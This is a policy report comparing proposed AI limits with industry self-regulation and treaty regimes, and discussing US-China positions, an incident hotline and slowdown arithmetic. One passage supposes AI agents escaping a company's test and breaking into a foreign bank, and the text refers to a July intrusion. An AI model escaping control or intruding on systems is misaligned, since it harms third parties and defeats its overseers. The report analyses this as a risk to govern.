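Critics of an IAEA for AI often argue that AI, unlike a bomb, has thousands of uses, so strict controls would also restrict its use in hospitals and schools. Uranium is a closer comparison, since it can fuel power stations as well as bombs, and the IAEA lets countries use it for energy while checking that they don't divert it to weapons. But inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. They have no equally simple test for an AI model, which may be able to help a doctor and a hacker equally well.

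Another objection in Hatz's review is that AI is digital and hard to detect. A thief can copy a finished model in hours, and no inspector can count the copies. The usual reply is that chips are physical and come from very few suppliers. This is a good reply for the largest training runs, but Anthropic's figures have weakened it for smaller ones, and it never helped much with copies or open-weight models.

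Critics also say that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments led in nuclear technology. This is less of a problem than it seems, because national law already makes private nuclear companies admit inspectors. But governments know less about building AI than they did about nuclear technology. The IAEA's founders included the governments that had built the bomb, but no government has built a frontier model, so an AI agency would have to recruit from the companies it inspects or depend on groups like METR.

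Wasil sees a political difference, in that nobody doubted after Hiroshima what a nuclear weapon could do, while experts still disagree about whether and when AI will cause a catastrophe. The July intrusion has made the danger easier to imagine, but it killed no one. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. On that view, even a shared fear of AI would not be enough until the leading countries saw restraint as in their own interest.

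Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it gives people words for the problem, shows which approaches have already failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. For example, her review includes a warning about secrecy from the philosopher Toby Ord. He found that Soviet spies got past even the security at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, and concluded that a leading AI project could not count on keeping its key ideas from close rivals. An AI agreement that depended on one company hiding its best algorithms would therefore be fragile, however good the inspectors were.

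The comparison may be most misleading about time. Twenty-four years passed between Baruch's speech and the treaty's entry into force, and in that time six more countries acquired the bomb or came close. AI developers replace their best models every few months. However, nuclear safeguards have to keep working for as long as plutonium exists, while Wasil argues that an AI agreement need only delay advanced systems until researchers learn how to control them. If Amodei is right that one or two extra years would help a great deal, an imperfect system of chip counts and resident evaluators could be worth having even if better algorithms soon made it obsolete.

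## What other bodies achieved when companies had to be bound

Other industries have tried most of the arrangements that people now propose for AI. Companies have inspected one another, signed codes of conduct and helped governments write treaties against their own products. The results range from the near-disappearance of a profitable chemical to a safety programme whose members polluted more than similar companies outside it.

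### Nuclear operators who grade one another

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government rules but also told the industry to police itself. By December the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Utility executives make up its board, and it writes its standards with the industry's help.

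The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes INPO's reviews in its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), part of which INPO wrote. INPO visits each plant about every two years. A full peer review takes 18 to 25 people, compared with six on METR's team at Anthropic. The reviewers watch crews handle simulated emergencies and examine everything from maintenance to management. INPO also grades plants from 1 (best) to 5. It has about 375 staff, some of them on loan from the industry, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

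INPO keeps the grades confidential. As of 2010, its president read them out once a year at a closed meeting of the chief executives, and any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

Poor grades also raise a plant's insurance costs, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for each reactor site, to pay for cleaning up after an accident. Operators buy it from a mutual insurer that they own, which sees INPO's reports. INPO can suspend a member that ignores its findings, and an operator outside INPO would have to convince the insurer that its oversight was equally good. An operator that lost its insurance could not lawfully run the plant, so INPO membership is close to compulsory, although no law requires it.

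INPO needed time to acquire this authority. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research group, some members challenged it in its first five years. The turning point was Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where INPO began reporting serious problems in December 1984. Some employees were sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel that INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

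The companies accepted all this because an accident at one plant could ruin the others. Voters and regulators might respond by closing every reactor, and federal law requires all reactor owners to help pay for a very large accident at any one of them. Their share can currently exceed $150 million per reactor. The blogger Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact".

American plants now have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than in the 1980s, and INPO last gave a grade of 5 late in that decade. It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years and no group of plants stayed outside INPO for comparison. INPO's reviews also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had been an INPO member for two decades, discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

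The main weakness of this precedent for AI is that safer plants also made more money. American reactors produced less than 60% of their possible output in 1980 and now produce over 90%, partly because they break down less. Utilities also competed little with one another. INPO has never asked its members to agree to build fewer or smaller reactors, which is closer to what AI developers would have to do under a pacing agreement.

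### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and few distinguished between companies. Canada's chemical industry started the Responsible Care code in 1985. The American trade association adopted it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Nash, who studied such codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public distrusts.

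The association wrote six codes with more than 100 management practices, but none set a pollution target that companies had to meet. A company could meet the pollution code by redesigning a factory or, in principle, by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves every year. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but ten years later it had expelled nobody.

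King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether it worked. They used the emissions that American plants must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants of about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they calculated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and compared that with what it did emit:

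relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more. King and Lenox then compared members with non-members year by year.

Large, well-known companies, which had the most reputation to lose, joined most often. So did companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for the protection of a good name and then made less effort.

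They note that the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company mainly with its own past. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at first, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' emission cuts, and weaker evidence that it slowed them. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in the period, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

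Later work strengthened the criticism on pollution but weakened it on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used statistical methods meant to correct for the kind of company that joins. They estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%, though a second method put the number prevented at only 0.66.

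These findings can be reconciled because companies have more reason to prevent accidents than to reduce routine pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, so managers have good reason to take a colleague's safety advice. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, and neighbours may never notice it. Accidents also hurt competitors, but Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that this harm became smaller after the programme began. The programme may have reassured people, whether or not their trust was justified.

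King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry, after some initial resistance, responded to the criticism by bringing in outside verification and a way to discipline members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found that the outside certification made mandatory in 2005 had no significant effect on accidents, so outside certification alone is not enough. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that outsiders now audit nearly 1,200 facilities and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but it gives no figures for non-members, so it cannot show what the programme contributed.

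Like early Responsible Care, the White House accord of September 2026 leaves each company to design its own controls. But the accord calls for an outside auditor from the start, while the chemical industry took more than a decade to require one.

### Chemical companies and the inspectors they helped design

The same American trade association had a much better experience with a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into private factories, because many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* gives the example of ballpoint pen makers, who use an ink solvent that can be turned into mustard gas.

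Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the world's chemical industry took part in the talks from 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. The American industry mainly wanted to protect its trade secrets and keep the burden reasonable. It helped write the rules on inspections and confidential information. It also tested them in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC* reports. AI developers could likewise test inspection rules at data centres before any government had to commit to a treaty.

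A company that makes or uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical declares it to its own government, which passes the information to the treaty's organisation in The Hague. The organisation's inspectors visit a selection of plants, usually with two to five days' notice, and compare the declarations with the equipment and records. A member state can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, though none had done so by 2025. The host may cover up equipment unrelated to the suspicion, provided it makes every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion some other way.

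National law sets the penalties for companies that commit breaches. An American company that refuses an inspection faces a civil fine, which Congress originally set at up to $25,000. Someone who helps to make a chemical weapon can go to prison for life. Congress also weakened the inspections by letting the president refuse one on grounds of national security and by barring inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

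The industry had its own reasons to support the treaty. Its main American association had 193 members with over 90% of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, according to the federation's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. By the 1990s, hardly any of their income came from weapons, and many of them wanted to repair a reputation that Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, had helped to damage. They also stood to lose exports if the Senate refused to ratify the treaty, because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out (Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force* calls these restrictions embargoes). The Senate ratified it by 74 votes to 26.

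By July 2023 the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. That is an impressive result, but it concerns governments' stockpiles. Nobody can measure how many companies would have sold ingredients to weapon makers if there had been no inspections. The worst violations since the treaty took effect in 1997 have also come from governments, notably Syria's, which used chemical weapons on its own people after joining.

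Developers could accept a similar treaty against AI help with biological weapons without giving up much revenue, since such requests are a tiny part of their business. A limit on capability, however, would affect their main product. The chemical industry's support for its treaty also had limits. ICCA, the international association of chemical producers, has since argued that the treaty's organisation should keep to a narrow remit and not suggest that the industry is fundamentally unsafe.

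### DuPont and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closest to what pacing would require, because it made companies stop selling something profitable. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, had about a quarter of the world market, a share worth $600 million a year by 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

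DuPont promised in 1975 to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It spent most of the next decade opposing regulation, arguing that the science was unsettled. In the early 1980s, when the government was unsympathetic to regulation and there was little public concern, it also stopped funding its research on substitutes.

Its position changed in 1986, the year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the change largely to DuPont's commercial interests. America had banned CFCs in most spray cans in the 1970s, while European competitors kept selling them for that use. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market and had too many factories for the remaining demand, so the price hardly rose for more than ten years. New American rules seemed likely.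 A treaty would bind the Europeans as well, and DuPont preferred the treaty's slower timetable to what American regulators wanted.

Restricting CFCs would also create a market for substitutes, which were harder to make, would sell for five to ten times as much, and would face fewer competitors. No customer would buy them while CFCs remained legal and cheap. Most customers could easily afford the change because CFCs were a small part of the cost of their products. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of the gas, a substitute at ten times the price would add $9. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance with environmentalists one of "the green and the greedy".

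In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still refused three senators' request to stop producing CFCs. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, the company announced that it would phase them out, as NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas gives the company's own explanation, that it had followed the best available science. Greenpeace's critical case study *Du Pont* stresses how long the company had delayed. Both accounts may be true, since the new evidence also made tighter rules almost certain.

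Governments wrote the limits, but DuPont and its British competitor ICI influenced their negotiating positions (Falkner, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, 2005). The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs from the 1986 level by about the end of the 1990s. To establish the 1986 level, the American environmental regulator gave companies 30 days to report what they had made, imported and exported that year (EPA, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, 1987). Each country checks its own companies and reports the totals to the treaty's secretariat. In 1990 the members agreed to a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for it.

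The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that countries outside the treaty could not trade CFCs with members, which kept producers from moving abroad. The OECD called this use of trade restrictions novel. The treaty came into force only once at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had joined, so nobody had to cut production while most of the market carried on. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

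Members have since eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty controls, and UN scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 condition by about 2040. At least one group of producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Monitoring stations could detect the breach without factory inspections because the gas stays in the air for decades, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace.

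DuPont got only part of what it wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs, and electronics companies switched to washing circuit boards with water-based cleaners instead of waiting for a new DuPont product. DuPont also lost part of the market for substitutes, because some of them also damaged the ozone layer and were limited too. Similarly, an AI company that helped write a limit could not count on keeping control of it.

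A better substitute would make this success easier to repeat with AI. If developers could sell a model as useful as a frontier system but much easier to control, the company best at making it might campaign for a ban on models that are harder to control. At present, more capable models earn more, and no developer has an obviously safer design that customers prefer.

### Companies that screen orders for DNA

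Laboratories can order custom-made DNA online, and the sellers want to avoid supplying anyone with the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which now has dozens of members in North America, Europe and Asia. By its own estimate, its members have about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity. It is perhaps the closest existing equivalent to a voluntary consortium of AI developers.

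The members wrote a common protocol for screening their own orders. They compare each sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and keep records. If a sequence matches, a specialist decides whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. If not, the company refuses the order. The consortium can exclude a company that does not follow the protocol, but that company can still sell DNA in most countries.

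Its large members had good reasons to join. A journalist had embarrassed the industry in 2006 by ordering a fragment of smallpox DNA by post, and a serious accident would probably bring harsh regulation. But competitors that skip screening can charge less and deliver sooner, and the cost of screening grows relative to the price as DNA gets cheaper. If screening costs $5 an order, it adds 1% to a $500 order and 10% to a $50 order.

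Nobody has measured how many attacks the screening has prevented, if any. Tests have exposed large gaps. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers in a test they had cleared with the FBI, and 36 suppliers shipped them. A customer can also split an order among several companies so that none of them sees the whole sequence. Laboratories can buy machines that print short pieces of DNA in-house, and the seller then can't see what the customer makes, which is much the same problem as with an open-weight model.

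AI has opened another gap. Microsoft researchers and their partners reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software no longer recognised them. They told the software's makers before publishing, and after an update the programs caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins that seemed most likely to work. The companies made the update within months and without a law, which shows that voluntary cooperation can work when everyone wants the same flaw fixed and nobody loses sales by fixing it.

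Governments have moved slowly towards making screening compulsory. A 2024 American framework made federal research funding conditional on buying only from suppliers that screen, but did not regulate the suppliers directly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. That July, his administration's AI plan called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers with strong screening. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require companies selling in the European Union to screen. Many of the consortium's members have long supported mandatory rules, since these would also bind the competitors that undercut them, and Amodei makes much the same argument for regulating AI.

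### Airlines, banks and the threat of exclusion

Two other systems assess countries instead of companies, but companies face the consequences when their government fails. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and since 1999 has audited how governments supervise their airlines. It cannot ground a plane, but other countries can act on its findings. In 2015 it publicly flagged serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which barred new Thai services there. These restrictions affected well-run airlines as well as careless ones, so well-run airlines had good reason to press their government for reform. The agency removed its flag in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

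The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade association, also requires its members to pass a safety audit every two years or so. Audited airlines have fewer accidents, but careful airlines are more likely to volunteer for an audit, so the difference overstates the audit's effect.

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, a role similar to the aviation agency's in safety. Its member governments write the standards and evaluate one another. It puts countries with serious gaps on a "grey list" and the worst offenders, currently including Iran and North Korea, on a black list. Neither list has the force of a treaty, but banks elsewhere treat listed countries as risky, ask their customers more questions, and sometimes refuse business. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), estimated that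 grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output.

Listed countries tend to pass the laws that the task force wants, but it is much less clear that less money is laundered there as a result. UN researchers estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized less than 1% of criminal proceeds. An AI regime built on the same model, as Trager and his colleagues propose, might likewise produce many good laws before it changed what happened in data centres.

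*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2026) would apply exclusion more directly. Most businesses use AI through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a developer's model. Bayer suggests licensing these APIs, perhaps under a special internet domain, so that a developer that broke the rules would lose its connection to customers. This could hurt a company that sells access, but it would not affect a model that people run on their own machines or a developer that uses its best model only internally.

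### What the cases have in common

| Body | Who wrote the rules | Who checked | What a breach cost | Why the largest joined | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Nuclear operators | Peers and INPO staff, with the NRC behind them | Higher premiums, perhaps insurance and the right to operate | One accident could close every plant | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, but no comparison group |
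| Responsible Care | Trade association | The companies themselves; outsiders later | In theory, membership | To repair a shared reputation | No faster cuts in pollution; fewer accidents |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | States, with industry's help | International inspectors | Fines or prison under national law | Little revenue at risk; exports to protect | All declared stockpiles destroyed; effect on companies unknown |
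| Montreal Protocol | States, under industry influence | National regulators, and measurements of the air | Penalties under national law; loss of trade for countries outside | Stricter national rules were coming, and substitutes paid better | About 99% of controlled substances eliminated |
| Gene Synthesis Consortium | DNA companies | The companies themselves | Membership | Fear of scandal and regulation | No count of attacks prevented; tests found large gaps |
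| Aviation audits | States | UN auditors and foreign regulators | New routes, sometimes all access | Airlines need foreign airports | Governments reformed; effect on accidents hard to isolate |
| Financial Action Task Force | Governments | Other governments' experts | Foreign money and banking links | Banks need foreign partners | Capital inflows fall after listing; effect on crime unclear |

Companies gave up something valuable when they would otherwise have lost their market, their insurance or their legal right to operate. A code backed only by membership could still help when the members already had a strong interest in the result, as with chemical accidents. Industry expertise improved several of these systems. None of them involved rivals agreeing, without government backing, to hold back their main product.

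These cases are famous partly because most of them worked, so they make such bodies look more reliable than they are. Two less famous attempts went badly. In 2004 the American securities regulator let the largest investment banks mostly assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns had collapsed, and its chairman called the design "fundamentally flawed". Federal regulators also left the storage of toxic coal ash to electricity companies, which had a voluntary plan for it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. Even among the famous cases, the two that relied most on the companies' own word have the weakest results.

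AI also differs from all seven in ways that affect how much they can teach.

| Field | Companies to bind | What they could do instead | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 26 American operators in 2010 | Run the same plants more safely | Reactors last for decades |
| Chemical safety | About 160 American members in 1996 | Make the same products more cleanly | Slow |
| Chemical weapons | About 2,000 in the United States | Sell the same chemicals for peaceful uses | Slow, with occasional new agents |
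| CFCs | Fewer than six major producers | Sell dearer substitutes | Thirteen years from first warning to treaty |
| Synthetic DNA | Dozens of members, and others outside | Refuse a few orders | Fast, with falling prices |
| Aviation | Hundreds of airlines | Fly the same routes more safely | New aircraft take years to approve |
| Banking | Thousands of banks | Refuse risky customers | Moderate, faster with cryptocurrency |
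| Frontier AI | Three leaders, and many followers close behind | Sell current models with stronger safeguards | New flagships every few months |

The small number of leading AI companies is an advantage in setting binding limits. Belfield expected international rules to concentrate on between five and ten companies, about the same number that made most of the world's CFCs. But CFCs were easier to limit because newcomers could not download a production plant, as they can some AI models, and DuPont had a more profitable product to move to.

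Speed is the bigger problem. INPO existed nine months after Three Mile Island, but it took until 1988 to show that it could help force out a utility's management. The ozone treaty took thirteen years, and sixteen years after founding their consortium, gene synthesis companies were still waiting for a general legal duty to screen. If Amodei is right that the dangerous period could begin within a year, a new AI body would not have time to build authority this slowly. It would have to rely on an existing power, such as the European Union's power to take a model off the market or a chip maker's control over supplies.

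## Whether limits could hold without Washington and Beijing

The three leading developers are based in the United States, which can fine them, prosecute them or stop their models. Many of the companies closest behind them are based in China. In the autumn of 2026 both governments spoke about the risks of AI, but neither offered to slow its companies.

### What Washington wants

Trump answered Amodei's September essay within a day. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed unidentified "negative forces". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He also told a conference by phone that the danger was "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an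 AI slowdown*. His host on the call was Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, who also considers the risks overblown.

Xi Jinping's state visit later that month did not change Trump's mind. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and should not cooperate with China on the technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he explained.

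He does not object to companies being careful on their own. Crowell & Moring report that he described his approach, which includes the White House accord, as corporate "self-policing". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wants the companies to lead on safety, because he fears that hasty regulation would lose the race to China. But the developers say competition prevents them from slowing down alone, so permission to do so helps them little.

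Federal policy follows the same line. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. Its four heads include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC. They have 120 days, until early February 2027, to consult companies, consumer groups and religious organisations and report on AI's risks and opportunities. A task force meant to preserve America's lead is unlikely to recommend a slowdown.

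Still, the American position could change quickly. The June directive that took two Anthropic models offline followed a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. This suggests the administration will stop models when it sees a threat to national security. Another incident like the one in July might have the same effect if it did more damage.

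### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government objected to Amodei's essay mainly because it combined a proposed slowdown with measures against China. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" will only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times was harsher and called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

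Chinese leaders do talk about the risks. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage them. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes Xi saying that the two countries must ensure that AI "is always under human control". Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Xi's public remarks were more cautious, but they included no promise to hold back a Chinese developer.

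China also wants its own international AI body. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with a provisional seat in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partners, presumably excluding China, and says most are in the Global South. Chinese officials present the organisation as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, which is very different from inspecting AI developers. But it could attract governments that want access to AI and have no frontier developer.

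The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths and had 24 signatories by the summer. Another 34 countries supported a related American statement in favour of growth through AI. An agency with real powers over AI would need members from both camps, but so far each camp has organised to get more AI, not to limit it. Both governments also took part in the UN's Global Dialogue, which cannot bind anyone.

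### The incident hotline

The September visit did produce one new arrangement. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The two countries also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same clause but uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House says the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is small, but the two governments are describing a one-sentence agreement differently, and they will need to take more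 care with a definition of a dangerous model.

The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The announcement also places no limit on what companies may build.

The hotline's main use would be to prevent an accident from becoming a conflict. If agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take this for an attack by the American government. Washington could call promptly to explain what had happened and help the bank remove the intruders. But Washington can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI itself was slow to notice the intrusion in July. The hotline therefore depends on companies detecting such accidents and reporting them to their governments.

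A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Still, a modest channel can come before a real limit. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before the first SALT agreement, though that pace would be far too slow for generative AI.

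### Whether slowing down hands over the lead

Trump's argument that a slowdown would only help China depends partly on how far behind Chinese models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. He estimated that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

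Suppose the leading Western companies halve their pace and the Chinese follower does not. Over the next six months the leaders make three months' worth of their usual progress. The follower makes six months' worth, which is enough to draw level:

time to catch up = gap ÷ (follower's pace − leaders' pace) = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 6 months

Without the agreement, the leaders would have made six months' progress in that time instead of three, so the agreement has delayed the most capable AI by three months. If the leaders instead kept to three-quarters of their normal pace, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, but the delay would still be three months. As long as the follower keeps its speed, the delay can't be longer than the lead the leaders started with.

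This is a strong argument against a long slowdown by Western companies alone, but a weaker one against a short slowdown. Raschka's estimate covers only publicly available models, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released. If Amodei is right that the American lead is six to twelve months at best, the same calculation gives twelve to twenty-four months before China catches up, and a delay of up to a year.

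Catching up is also easier than overtaking. A follower knows that an ability is possible and often roughly how the leader achieved it. Once it catches up, it has to find the next improvement itself, so it may slow down.

The members could also agree to resume their normal pace if an outsider came within, say, one month of them. With a three-month lead, they could then use two months and keep the third. But they would need a reliable measure of the outsider's progress, and a Chinese developer could hide its best model until it was ready to pass them. A member that no longer wanted the limit would also have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

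### How much followers learn from the leaders

The calculation assumes that the follower's pace does not depend on the leaders'. That is doubtful, because followers learn partly from the leaders' models. The most disputed method is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For example, a developer might send a stronger model a million programming problems and train its own model on the answers.

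If the leaders release better models less often, a follower that relies on distillation has less to learn from. Suppose part of the follower's progress depends on the leaders, and that part halves when the leaders' progress halves, while the rest continues as before.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leaders | Follower's pace (normal = 1) | Months until it catches up | Months of delay gained |
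|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| One third | 0.83 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Half | 0.75 | 12 | 6 |
| Two thirds | 0.67 | 18 | 9 |
| All | 0.5 | Never | Grows for as long as the slowdown lasts |

Nobody has published a reliable figure for this share. In September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

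In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The same article cites one unnamed American official, who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason why Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers, who called it one factor among several. (Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones.)

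Washington's view, as that official described it, fits badly with Trump's argument. If distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, Chinese developers would slow considerably when the Americans did, and a pacing agreement would gain more time than the simple calculation suggests. If distillation is only one of several factors, the fear of losing the lead is better founded. There is no reliable figure for how much of the narrowing is due to distillation, so the question remains open.

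The effect on companies that distil the leaders' models also depends on the kind of limit. A company must query a model to distil it, so a cap on training alone would leave it free to keep learning from the models already on sale, perhaps for months. Limits on release would cut off new material sooner but reduce the leaders' sales. Better detection of suspicious customers might achieve part of the same effect with a smaller loss of sales.

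### Asking for cooperation while withholding chips

Export controls are another way to slow a follower. If they cut the Chinese developer's pace to three-quarters of normal while the leaders halved theirs, the developer would need twelve months instead of six to close a three-month gap. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the controls to cover chips, chip-making machines and the remote use of data centres outside China. In his November essay, Amodei praises the hotline but still wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

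Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, speaking to the Associated Press, asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to computing. That is an obvious question for Beijing, where leaders could easily conclude that they were being asked to make a permanent disadvantage official, much as Moscow concluded about the Baruch Plan.

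Amodei's comparison with SALT is a partial answer. Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout those talks, and Washington and Moscow still agreed to limit their missiles. But the Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads and did not need American parts to build more. Chinese AI developers still want foreign chips, so export controls directly affect the technology an agreement would limit.

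The export controls also make inspection harder. A Chinese company that uses smuggled chips cannot admit foreign inspectors to its data centre without exposing the smuggling. Even a company with no smuggled chips might fear that an inventory of its hardware would help Washington find more gaps to close. The inspectors would need a rule against passing such information to export-control officials, and Congress might well object.

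Belfield's idea of letting China regain access to chips would give Beijing something to lose if it broke the agreement. It would also give Chinese developers more computing power, which would work against Amodei's plan to widen the American lead. The offer becomes less valuable as China's own chips improve, so Washington has a reason to make it early, but the administration is moving away from such an offer.

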